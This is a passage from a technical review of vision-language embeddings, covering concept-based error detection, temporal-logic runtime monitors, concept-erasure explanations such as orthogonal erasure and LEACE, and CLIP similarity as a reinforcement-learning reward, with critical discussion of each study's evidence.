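| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of layers within the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The test identified the faulty part correctly for about 90% of errors in the second row and almost all in the third. In the last row, it wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head. A "head error" means that a different linear classifier can still get the right class from the embedding. This can also be true when the encoder is damaged, so the label doesn't prove that retraining the head is the best repair.

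To find the concepts involved in the errors, Hu and colleagues then compared the satisfaction rates of every pair of the 18 concepts between correctly classified and misclassified trucks. The rates differed by an average of 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. A larger difference for encoder errors is expected, since the predicates depend on the encoder's output and not on the head. The ten truck predicates that changed most under encoder errors mainly involved wheels or text, and the researchers suggest that the model handles these two concepts badly.

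However, the trucks included only 8 encoder errors and 14 head errors. With 8 images, one image changes a rate by 0.125, so the largest differences, 0.25 to 0.45, come from a few photographs. Chance alone would make the average difference about 1.3 times as large for 8 images as for 14, and the observed ratio is 1.5. I would check wheels and text on more images before treating them as a diagnosis.

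### Flagging errors while the classifier is running

The same statistics can also help detect faulty images. For each class, Hu and colleagues recorded which predicates hold for at least 60% of the correctly classified images and which hold for at least 60% of the faulty ones. The detector evaluates all the predicates on a new image and flags it if its pattern overlaps more with the list for faulty images than with the list for correctly classified ones.

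Most of their tests used adversarial images, which are photographs with small changes calculated to fool the classifier. PGD, FGSM and FAB are standard methods for calculating these changes. The researchers built the lists from three quarters of the RIVAL10 test images and evaluated the detector on the rest.

| Type of fault | Faulty images flagged | Good images flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
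| PGD, limited change to each pixel | 67.8% | 20.8% |
| FAB, limited change to each pixel | 68.3% | 5.0% |
| FGSM, limited change to each pixel | 74.0% | 5.7% |
| PGD, limited total change | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 15.3% |
| Ordinary misclassifications | 16.3% | 4.9% |

The 9.7% is low partly because there was little to detect, as the ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those images correctly. A limit on the total change allows far less alteration than the same limit on each pixel, which let PGD reduce the model's accuracy to zero. The 60% cut-off gave the best detection accuracy, so all the figures may be slightly optimistic.

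The overall detection rate for ordinary misclassifications is poor, at 16.3%. This conflicts with the paper's introduction, which gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both kinds of fault. It also can't be an average of the rates for individual classes, which range from 50% to 100%, so it must come from a different calculation. The class rates are unreliable in any case, because they are based on a quarter of 163 errors, which is about 41 images, or four per class. The detector also raised many false alarms for some classes, flagging 92% of the correctly classified images of horses and similar animals.

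At its overall rates, the detector would catch about 27 of the 163 errors in the whole test set, with around 240 false alarms. Running CLIP alongside the ResNet18 and flagging disagreements would catch at least 89% of the errors, because CLIP was right on 145 of them. CLIP's accuracy of 98.79% implies only about 40 false alarms. Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too computationally demanding to run on every image. Their detector needs only the alignment map, which is one linear layer, and lists computed in advance. This takes much less computation, but the detector misses most of the ordinary mistakes that running CLIP would catch.

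Neither option is safe when CLIP is unreliable. The version used here was only 14.8% accurate on images with altered brightness. Hu and colleagues also point out that they studied one model and one dataset.

### Rules about what happens over time

A robot or a car needs rules about sequences of images, such as reaching a goal without ever entering a fire. Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as $\mathbf{F}$ ("at some point") and $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") to the usual "and", "or" and "not". The basic statements normally concern measured quantities such as position or speed. In *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025), they concern distances between embeddings:

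$$\mathbf{F}\big(dist(z, z_{goal}) \le \epsilon_1\big) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big(dist(z, z_{fire}) > \epsilon_2\big)$$

Here $z$ is the embedding of the current camera image, and $z_{goal}$ and $z_{fire}$ are target embeddings. Each target can come from a picture or, with a dual encoder, from a sentence. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the use of sentences with 16 images from a simulated house. Similarity to "fireplace and coffee table" was higher for images that showed these objects and fell as they went out of view. But their planner, which chooses a robot's actions to satisfy a formula, used only pictures as targets. They also left open how to choose the thresholds, since nobody can say what difference in the world an embedding distance of 0.1 corresponds to.

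*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) uses text to state and check a rule. Two of the three researchers also worked on the truck rule. Their example is a NASA rover that must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model helps to turn the English requirement into a temporal logic formula, and a program converts the formula into an automaton, a state machine that updates with each new image. CLIP compares each image with one caption about the path and another about the cone, and a caption counts as true if its similarity to the image is above 0.4. The paper presents an idea and a worked example but does not measure how often these judgements are right.

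The cut-off of 0.4 should be checked, because the modality gap affects comparisons with a fixed number, whereas it largely cancels in a strength predicate. If the similarity is the plain cosine, 0.4 is also high for CLIP, for which Alshehri and colleagues put the boundary between absent and present at 0.22. The right cut-off probably differs between captions, so each caption needs its own calibration.

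Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, offer a way to do that with a statistical guarantee. They collect $n$ recorded runs with labels for when the statement is true. From each run they take the largest distance to the target at any moment when it was true, which is the hardest case to detect in that run. They then sort these $n$ distances and use the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, with

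$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

With 19 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 18. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, there is at least a 90% chance that the monitor detects every moment at which the statement is true. The guarantee covers only misses, so a very loose threshold would meet it while raising constant false alarms. For a simulated car that had to reach a goal, the threshold with this guarantee detected 93% of the relevant moments, up from 83% with a threshold chosen to balance misses and false alarms. The share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%.

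Their targets are again pictures, but the procedure needs only one number per image and would work just as well with the similarity to a caption. It requires a set of labelled runs, which text directions were supposed to make unnecessary, but setting a single threshold should take fewer labels than finding a whole direction. The guarantee doesn't extend to conditions that differ from the recorded runs, such as a new building or different lighting.

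On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor had an average F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of true events detected with the share of detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect). Qwen2-VL-2B, a generative vision-language model, scored 0.39 when asked whether each step was complete. That comparison covers five tasks and a small model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current generative models. The embedding monitor got the order of the steps right in four of the five tasks. It failed where the encoder gave different steps similar embeddings.

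Other monitors don't use similarity scores. The planning system in *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) sends each statement to a generative model, which answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and the system treats "unknown" as false. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, train a model to predict from images how strongly each basic temporal statement holds. After one calibration, their monitor can certify any formula built from those statements. Adding a new kind of statement would presumably require more training, whereas a dual encoder only needs another caption.

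For driving, the choice may depend on the kind of rule. In *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues give spatial relationships between the car and the things around it as their example of what safety properties describe. Dual encoders perform close to chance on many such relationships, so a caption like "a pedestrian in front of the car" would make a poor predicate even with a carefully calibrated threshold.

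## Which concepts does a classifier's behaviour depend on?

A classifier can satisfy the truck rule without using wheels to recognise trucks. To test whether its prediction depends on wheels, one has to change the wheels and see whether the prediction changes. Canizales and colleagues make such changes to an image's embedding. They map it into CLIP's space, erase one or more concepts there, map the result back and run the classifier's head on it.

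The method explains behaviours, where a behaviour is a set of images that the model treats alike, such as the trucks it recognises or the trucks it mistakes for cars. The model may label a single photograph as it does because of something peculiar to that photograph, so an explanation that fits most of the set is better evidence about the model than one that fits a single image.

### Sets that keep a prediction and sets that change it

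Earlier work on formal explanations looked for small sets of input features, such as pixels, that determine a prediction. Canizales and colleagues look for small sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction while all other concepts stay. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set has the same effect.

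Suppose a classifier predicts "truck" whenever the evidence adds up to at least 3, and in one photograph wheels contribute 3, metal 2 and road 1. Wheels alone preserve the prediction, and so do metal and road together, so the abductive explanations are {wheels} and {metal, road}. The contrastive explanations are {wheels, metal} and {wheels, road}, because erasing either pair leaves less than 3 and changes the prediction. Erasing any single concept leaves at least 3, so someone who erased one concept at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

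Each concept in an explanation also has a sign. The embeddings are mean-centred, so a concept's strength can be negative. For example, "flight (−)" means the image's embedding points away from flight, relative to the average image. To explain a behaviour, the researchers count how many of its images each signed explanation applies to.

### Three ways to erase a concept

Ideally, erasing a concept would set its strength to zero and leave the strengths of the others unchanged. The simplest method, plain projection, subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along the concept's direction. Suppose the concepts are $c_1 = (1, 0)$ and $c_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the embedding is $z = (1, 1)$. The concepts' strengths are their dot products with $z$, which are 1 and 1.4. Projecting out $c_1$ changes the embedding to $(0, 1)$. This reduces the strength of $c_1$ to 0, but it also reduces the strength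 of $c_2$ from 1.4 to 0.8, because the two directions overlap.

Canizales and colleagues propose orthogonal erasure, which makes the smallest change to $z$ that zeroes the erased scores and preserves the rest:

$$r = z - C\,G^{+}\big(C^\top z - t\big), \qquad G = C^\top C$$

The columns of $C$ are the concept vectors, and $G^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $G$. The list $t$ contains the target scores, which are 0 for erased concepts and the original dot products for the others. In the example, $t = (0, 1.4)$ and the result is $(0, 1.75)$, whose dot product with $c_2$ is still 1.4.

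This preserves dot products, but the researchers define concept strength as a cosine. The cosine with $c_2$ falls from 0.99 to 0.8, as it does under plain projection, because $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 1.75)$ point in the same direction. With more dimensions the two methods can give different directions, but orthogonal erasure still doesn't guarantee that the other strengths stay the same. It can also move an embedding a long way when concepts are similar. If the cosine between $c_1$ and $c_2$ were 0.9, erasing $c_1$ would give about $(0, 3.06)$, more than twice the length of the original.

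SpLiCE-style erasure sets a word's weight to zero in SpLiCE's word list for the image, then rebuilds the embedding from the remaining words. The rebuilt embedding differs from the original even when no word is erased. SpLiCE also gives no weight to many concepts that are present in the image, so erasing one of them has no effect.

LEACE, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), works from images labelled as having or lacking the concept. Let $\delta$ be the average embedding of the images with the concept minus that of the images without it, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. For a single concept, LEACE amounts to

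$$r = z - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}(z-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{+}\delta}\;\delta$$

LEACE shifts each embedding along the line between the two groups' averages, by an amount that depends on how strongly a linear classifier would detect the concept in it. Afterwards both groups have the same average, and no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to plain projection if the embeddings have mean zero and identity covariance.

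*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out two limits of LEACE's guarantee: LEACE removes at most one direction for each yes-or-no concept, and groups with equal averages can still differ in how a linear score ranks them. *LIBERTy* (2026), which applies LEACE to language models, adds that erasure is ill-defined for a concept with no "absent" value, such as a person's occupation. LEACE also brings back the need for labels. RIVAL10's labels cover 18 attributes but not words such as "milk" or "taxi", so most of the labels in this study presumably came from a model.

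### Searching through the sets

Checking even one abductive explanation exactly is impossible with a realistic vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 300 concepts and the explanation contains ten, the prediction must stay the same under all $2^{290}$ combinations of erasures among the other 290. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. Under this assumption, if the prediction stays the same with all 290 erased, it also stays the same with fewer erased, so a single run of the head is enough to check the explanation.

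The assumption fails whenever a concept counts against the predicted class. If the truck photograph also shows grass, which contributes −1, wheels alone still give a total of 3 and preserve the prediction, but restoring the grass lowers the total to 2 and changes the prediction.

To see how often this happens, the researchers took the 50 most widely shared explanations for each of ten behaviours and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time. Where there were enough images to run the test, the abductive explanations still held in 52.5% to 99.1% of cases. The researchers say this supports the assumption in a probabilistic sense. That is fair for the best results, but nearly half of the tests failed for rivers that a ResNet18 mistook for annual crops. A set of concepts that fails this often isn't sufficient for the prediction as defined.

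Contrastive explanations depend less on the monotonicity assumption, because one erasure that changes the prediction is already an example. The researchers prove that checking only the full erasure of each set identifies the same minimal sets with or without monotonicity. Their programs still rely on monotonicity when shortening a set, because they drop concepts one at a time and stop when no single removal works. Without monotonicity, the programs could miss a smaller set that requires dropping two concepts at once.

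The researchers used three search algorithms:

- NaiveEnum tries every set of one or two concepts, which makes 45,150 sets for a vocabulary of 300.
- XpEnum uses the fact that every contrastive explanation shares a concept with every abductive one, as in the truck example. It proposes a set that overlaps all the contrastive explanations found so far. If the set preserves the prediction, it contains an abductive explanation. If not, the concepts outside it contain a new contrastive one.
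- XpSatEnum collects the explanations found for any image in a behaviour and tests each of them on all the other images.

### What the search found

Canizales and colleagues studied five models: CLIP as a zero-shot classifier, and a ResNet18 and a VGG19 for each of two datasets, RIVAL10 and EuroSAT (27,000 satellite images showing ten types of land). They built the vocabularies from common caption words, removed near-duplicates and words too close to the class names, then kept the 150 to 300 words with the largest average strength. They studied twelve behaviours, half of them mistakes, using at most 700 images for each.

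The evaluation included only images for which erasing the whole vocabulary changed the prediction, so every image was guaranteed at least one explanation. Orthogonal erasure of 300 independent directions removes more than half of CLIP's 512 dimensions, which might change many predictions whatever the directions represented. Repeating the search with random directions would test this.

The table gives some of the most widely shared explanations, with the share of images each one covers.

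| Model and behaviour | Abductive, orthogonal erasure | Contrastive, LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars recognised | flight (−), 88% | wheel (+) and barrier (−), 89% |
| ResNet18, trucks misclassified | taxi (+), 63% | civic (+), 75% |
| ResNet18, annual crops recognised | plate (+), 99% | plate (+), 96% |
| VGG19, annual crops recognised | modest (+), 96% | beach (+), 92% |
| VGG19, cats recognised | milk (+), 57% | agricultural (−), 35% |
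| CLIP, frogs recognised | reptile (+), 94% | insect (+) and monarch (−), 78% |

A few explanations cover most images. An image could have thousands of explanations, but for each of the four behaviours that the researchers discuss in most detail, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. When they split a behaviour's images randomly in half, the most common explanations were usually much the same in both halves. The explanations are therefore stable, but not necessarily meaningful. "Modest" covers 96% of the satellite images of crops that the VGG19 recognises, and it is hard to say what a modest field would look like. Some sets of mistakes are also very small. The percentages for deer that the VGG19 mistook for cars are all multiples of 20, which suggests that there were about five such images.

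Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. This is partly a result of how coverage is counted, because an explanation applies to an image only if all of its signs match and no smaller part of it would be enough.

The researchers asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro which words were relevant to each behaviour. Most explanations were wholly or partly plausible, with CLIP doing best and VGG19 worst. The researchers suspect that a poor alignment map, rather than the model's reasoning, may explain VGG19's result. Even for CLIP, one of the five most common explanations for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The test is also weak at detecting shortcuts, because a background that usually accompanies a class will tend to pass as relevant. The researchers give water in pictures of ships as an example of a spurious concept, yet their instructions to Gemini list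 "wet" as relevant to ships.

They also found explanations such as bay (+) with velvet (−) for ships, and suggest that the model separates the coastal meaning of "bay" from the colour of a horse. But an image classifier receives no text, so the ambiguity is in the vector that CLIP's text encoder returns for "bay", and adding velvet may simply correct for it.

Running times for a behaviour with 700 images varied greatly:

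| Search | Orthogonal erasure | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpEnum | 5 to 10 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | Often over the 10-hour limit |
| NaiveEnum | 1.5 to 2 hours | 1.5 to 2 hours | Nearly 2 hours for 150 concepts, about 10 for 500 |
| XpSatEnum | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | Slowest, and could run out of memory |

LEACE is slow because it needs a new calculation for every set of concepts. It produced almost no abductive explanations, because XpEnum ran out of time before reaching them and NaiveEnum keeps only one or two concepts, too few to preserve the prediction. SpLiCE produced no explanations for either VGG19, because rebuilding the embedding often changed the prediction before any concept had been erased. It also found none for the rivers that the ResNet18 misclassified as crops.

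### Does erasure show causation?

Erasing a concept and rerunning the head is an intervention, so it shows how the head responds to the changed embedding. Canizales and colleagues make the stronger claim that the concepts are causally relevant to the model's behaviour. This claim requires the edit to change the named concept and little else, and to produce an embedding that the model might plausibly encounter.

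Many edits don't meet the second condition. When "flight (−)" suffices for "car", the head has classified an embedding that retains almost nothing except that it points away from flight. No photograph has an embedding like that. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common ways of editing internal representations often produce ones outside the natural range. The paper calls this harmless when the difference doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious when it activates parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't. In the ResNet18 and VGG19 classifiers, only one linear layer follows the edit, so there are few hidden parts to activate. But nothing in training determined how that layer should treat such embeddings.

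The edit can also be incomplete. Orthogonal erasure reduces a concept's strength to zero in CLIP's space. But after the edited representation was mapped back to the ResNet18's space, a CAV trained on labelled pictures still gave horns a score of 0.42, compared with 0.65 when the representation was mapped to CLIP's space and back without the edit. If the prediction doesn't change after such an erasure, the model may still be relying on horns.

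Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in the language model BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. They scored each method on how completely it changed a target property, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and on how little it changed another property. Every method showed a tradeoff between the two. Methods that removed the target property were less reliable at every layer than methods that replaced one value with the other. They didn't test LEACE or any image model, but their result suggests that replacing the concept of wheels with an alternative may work better than deleting it.

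Another problem is that orthogonal erasure protects only the concepts in its vocabulary. If $c_2$ in the worked example is missing from the vocabulary, erasing $c_1$ is plain projection again, and the score for $c_2$ drops to 0.8. Any resulting change of prediction then counts as evidence that the head uses $c_1$, even if it uses only $c_2$. This may have happened with "civic". In captions the word often refers to a Honda, so erasing it probably removes much of "car", which the researchers had deliberately left out of the vocabulary.

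### Editing the picture instead

Canizales and colleagues also tested some of their contrastive explanations on the images themselves. They used an image generator to remove the concepts from photographs, usually replacing them with a white background. For example, they removed the sea and freight from pictures of ships, and the driver and parking area from pictures of cars. Erasing the same concepts from the embeddings had changed the predictions, but 96% of the edited images kept their original class.

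The edited images still had positive strengths for the removed concepts. The researchers conclude that the encoder may infer concepts from context, such as the sea from a ship. The direction for "sea" could also partly stand for ships. Comparing its scores for ships in dry dock and for empty sea would help to separate these possibilities. In either case, the contrastive explanation doesn't mean that the model would fail to recognise a ship without the sea, although most people would read it that way.

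This resembles the behaviour of the bottleneck models whose scores barely changed when a body part was hidden. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports the same result when birds' tails are hidden, even with large masks.

In another test, the background did matter for ships. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise to the object or to its surroundings in RIVAL10 images. For ships and birds, the probability of the right class often fell more when the noise was in the surroundings. This is compatible with the 96%, because a background can contribute to a prediction without being necessary for it. Noise also differs from removal because it adds its own pattern.

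*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared two established concept methods with the effect of hiding each concept in the picture. One was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a classifier's output is to small steps along a CAV. The rank correlation between TCAV scores and the effect of hiding the concept was 0.19 to 0.32 on photographs of faces, depending on the classifier, and 0.03 to 0.12 on everyday scenes. The other method, which trains a concept bottleneck model to imitate the classifier, reached a correlation of at most 0.29 on faces. Neither method erases concepts, so this is only indirect evidence about erasure, but it shows that conclusions from concept vectors can differ greatly from the effects of changing an image.

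Tokas and colleagues' own method uses text directions to make the edit. It takes the 50 images closest to a SigLIP direction, hides the patches that best match that direction, and records the change in the classifier's output. It doesn't need access to the classifier's weights. They report better agreement with the hiding test than for the other two methods. Some of this advantage is expected because both procedures hide part of a picture, and they ran an additional experiment to address this. A direction for "sea" that partly represents ships could still lead the method to hide part of a ship.

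One can also combine the two approaches by inserting internal values from an edited image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on an image with and without a visual cue, such as the water behind a bird. One layer at a time, they replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the run without the cue. In early layers, this removed most of the cue's effect on the prediction. From about 60% of the way through the network, it usually didn't, because the cue's influence had spread to other locations. The inserted values come from a real run of the network, so there is no need to invent an embedding, but the mixture of old and new values may still be unusual. Each test needs an edited image and a mask showing where the cue is, so the method suits backgrounds and objects better than a concept like "metallic".

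Image edits are less suited to abductive explanations, which concern what is enough to preserve a prediction, because a photograph can't show wheels and nothing else. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) instead tests whether changing one concept is enough to change the prediction. It generates several versions of a portrait in which the person is no longer young, then calculates the probability that the classifier labels that person as old.

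## Can a described goal serve as the reward for an agent that learns from images?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Someone has to write the function that computes this number. If a simulated humanoid is learning to stand up, the height of its centre of mass can serve as the reward, but it is much less clear how to score its joint angles if it is learning to sit in the lotus position. People can rate the agent's attempts instead, but that takes a lot of expensive feedback.

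A dual encoder allows a shortcut. The designer describes the goal in a sentence $l$, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The simulator draws the current state $s$ as an image $x_s$, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two:

$$R(s) = \cos\big(g_{img}(x_s),\, g_{txt}(l)\big)$$

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) tested this reward with CLIP, without training CLIP any further.

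A reward compares many images with one sentence, unlike zero-shot classification, which compares a single image with several sentences. The constant part of the modality gap shifts the reward of every state by about the same amount, so it does little harm. Irrelevant differences between images are a bigger problem. For example, if a brighter floor raises the similarity to "kneeling", the agent is rewarded for finding a brighter floor.

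### Goal-baseline regularisation

To reduce the influence of irrelevant features, Rocamonde and colleagues add a second sentence that describes the scene in its default state, such as "a humanoid robot". Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the current image, each of length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The regularised reward is

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2$$

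With $\alpha = 0$, the reward is the cosine similarity, because $\|s-g\|^2 = 2 - 2\,s\cdot g$ for vectors of length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the reward depends only on the image's position along the line.

Suppose the baseline is $(1, 0, 0)$, the goal is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the state is $(0.48, 0.64, 0.6)$. The third coordinate stands for something absent from both sentences, such as the lighting. Without projection, the reward is $0.288 + 0.512 = 0.8$. Full projection removes the third coordinate's effect on the reward by moving the state to $(0.64, 0.72, 0)$, which is nine tenths of the way from baseline to goal. The squared distance from there to the goal is 0.008, so the reward is 0.996.

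Full projection is closely related to subtracting one caption from another. If $t$ is the position along the line, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, then

$$t = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s\cdot(g-b)}{2\,(1 - b\cdot g)}$$

Under full projection ($\alpha = 1$), the reward depends on the image only through its dot product with $g-b$. As with any contrast, an image unrelated to both sentences falls between the baseline and the goal. In the example, the embedding $(0, 0, 1)$ has a plain reward of 0 but gets 0.9 under full projection, while an image that matches the baseline exactly gets 0.6. An agent could then get a higher reward by making the picture unrecognisable than by staying in the default state, which is a good reason to avoid $\alpha = 1$. Rocamonde and colleagues treated $\alpha$ as a setting to tune and found that most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

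### A pole, a car and a humanoid

The researchers first tested two classic tasks, CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and MountainCar, in which it drives a car up a hill. CLIP's reward for CartPole was highest when the pole was vertical. For MountainCar, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was so uneven along the way that no agent learned the task. When the researchers added realistic textures to MountainCar's very simple standard drawing and used goal-baseline regularisation, the reward followed the slope of the hill. Agents then succeeded every time for most values of $\alpha$, as they did in CartPole.

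They also had to remove the rule that ends a CartPole episode when the pole falls. With that rule in place, the agent learns to balance the pole from any positive reward, because it collects more reward in a longer episode.

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight poses. The researchers described each pose with the first sentence they tried and used no regularisation. The agents had a 100% success rate for five poses: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. The rate was 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and for crossed arms. Hands on hips and crossed arms both look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP can't tell them apart from it. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid, which has round feet. Regularisation didn't help with any of these three poses.

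In a basic evaluation, one author watched 100 episodes per pose and counted each one as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. For each pose, the researchers trained four agents from different random seeds and evaluated only the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. This selection needs no labels, so anyone using the method could do it, but one can infer little from a 100% success rate about how often a single training run works.

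The results also depended on how the scene looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%.

CLIP's size mattered even more. With the three smaller versions tested, no agent learned to kneel, while the largest public version, ViT-bigG-14, gave 100%. Yet the reward itself improved gradually with size. Rocamonde and colleagues measured its quality by

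$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between CLIP's reward and a human label for whether an image shows the goal. This distance fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest, so it would have been hard to predict from it when agents would start to succeed. The labelled images came from an agent trained with the largest model's reward, which may have made that model look better.

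### Matching a change in the picture to a change in the words

A related reward called ZeST scores how the image has changed since the start of the episode. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, introduced it a year earlier. The version for text that Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used is

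$$r_i = \big(g_{img}(x_i) - g_{img}(x_0)\big)\cdot\big(g_{txt}(l) - g_{txt}(l_0)\big)$$

where $x_0$ is the first image and $l_0$ describes the opposite action, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave". Any constant offset of images or texts cancels out. The first image lowers or raises all rewards in an episode equally, so it doesn't change their order. If the embeddings have length 1 and the sentences are the same, this reward ranks the images of an episode just as full goal-baseline projection does, up to the point where the projection reaches the goal.

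Cui and colleagues mostly used the cosine between the two changes instead of the dot product. The cosine ignores length, so a slightly open microwave door can score as high as a fully open one if the embedding has moved in the right direction.

Their results for text were poor. They used simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave or turning a knob, and checked how many of the 25 highest-scoring images showed the task completed. In the easiest version of the test, the average for CLIP depended strongly on how they specified the goal:

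| Goal given as | Top images that showed the goal |
|---|---|
| Images of the same kitchen | 90.8% |
| Images from the internet | 60.7% |
| Drawings | 41.9% |
| Text | 9.8% |
| (Random choice) | 11.4% |

The text result may slightly understate how well text works, because these figures use cosine similarity, and ordinary distance had worked better for text on another measure. Even so, the paper's successful agent-training experiment used pictures from the internet as goals.

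Adeniji and colleagues looked at how ZeST and two rewards from video-trained models behaved while a robot arm carried out a task correctly. The rewards were very noisy and didn't rise smoothly as the arm neared the end of the task. They concluded that such rewards were unsuitable for teaching a final task, and used them only for pretraining, mixed with a much larger reward for exploring new situations. Afterwards the agent learned each task from a hand-written reward. Their method, LAMP, normally takes its language reward from R3M, a model trained on videos of people, but ZeST also worked reasonably well on the one task where they tried it.

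Another of their tests raises doubts about how much the instructions contributed. For picking up a cup, pretraining on rewards for random snippets of Shakespeare worked about as well as pretraining on rewards for relevant instructions. Relevant instructions had a clear advantage only when the exploration reward was also used.

### A yes-or-no reward from competing goals

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, a study from Google DeepMind, turned CLIP's similarities into a decision about whether the agent has reached its goal. They compare the goal $l$ with other goals $l'$ that are possible in the same environment:

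$$p = \frac{e^{\,g_{img}(x)\cdot g_{txt}(l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'} e^{\,g_{img}(x)\cdot g_{txt}(l')/\tau}}$$

The reward is 1 if $p$ exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the image has a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the goal and 0.22 and 0.20 to two alternatives, then $p$ is about 0.95 at CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01. Comparing the goal with alternatives removes whatever makes an image similar to all the sentences, which a fixed cut-off on the cosine similarity would not do. However, this method requires a list of plausible alternatives.

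One study used CLIP to reward agents for finding, lifting and moving objects in a simulated house and for opening apps on a simulated Android phone. As the CLIP reward increased, the agents also succeeded more often at the real tasks, though the reward was consistently higher than their actual success. As encoder size increased from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the encoders detected success more accurately and the agents trained with them performed better.

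Wording had a large effect on the phone tasks. Sentences that described the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", worked better than instructions such as "Open [app]". The researchers attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which describe what a picture shows. "An open drawer" would therefore probably be a better goal description for an agent than "open the drawer".

### Similarity against a generative model's preferences

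These studies date from 2022 and 2023. Since then, many researchers have used generative vision-language models to produce the reward. In the method RL-VLM-F, the model sees two camera images and answers which is closer to the goal. A small network then learns a score $r$ for each image that fits these answers, with

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r(i)}}{e^{r(i)} + e^{r(j)}}$$

The agent receives its reward from this small network, so the large model doesn't have to run at every step.

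*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this with CLIP on six control tasks, such as balancing a pole, straightening a rope or opening a drawer, and four tasks in the video game Minecraft. The paper's own method, also called VLM-AR3L, adds a second network that compares the current image with an earlier one. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the preferences. The table averages the success rates of each method's best checkpoints.

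| Source of the reward | Six control tasks | Four Minecraft tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 67% | 35% |
| MineCLIP (fine-tuned on Minecraft videos) | not tested | 18% |
| RL-VLM-F | 100% | 45% |
| VLM-AR3L | 100% | 76% |
| Detailed hand-written reward | 100% | 66% |

CLIP's average for the six control tasks combines very different results. CLIP matched the other methods on three of the tasks but never succeeded at moving water without spilling it. In Minecraft, CLIP was not far behind RL-VLM-F and did slightly better at fighting spiders. Each single-task figure comes from only three training runs with five test episodes each. VLM-AR3L's lead over the hand-written reward comes mostly from milking a cow (95% compared with 38%), and the hand-written reward did better on two of the other three Minecraft tasks.

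Chen and colleagues also measured directly how often each model preferred the right image. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 70% to 91% of the time, depending on the task. CLIP's average was close to the 50% expected from guessing, but for opening a drawer it was right only 7% of the time. On that task, CLIP's similarity was usually higher for the image further from the goal, and too consistently to be noise. Some generative models did no better than CLIP. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was at or near 50% on every task. The CLIP model in this test was a ViT-L/14, a size with which Rocamonde and colleagues never got an agent to kneel. The comparison also left out newer dual encoders such as SigLIP 2.

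The measured disadvantage of similarity rewards also depends on the implementation. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reran the RL-VLM-F experiments and reported higher scores than the original study for CLIP and for RoboCLIP, a similarity reward for whole videos. It also reported a lower score for RL-VLM-F on one task.
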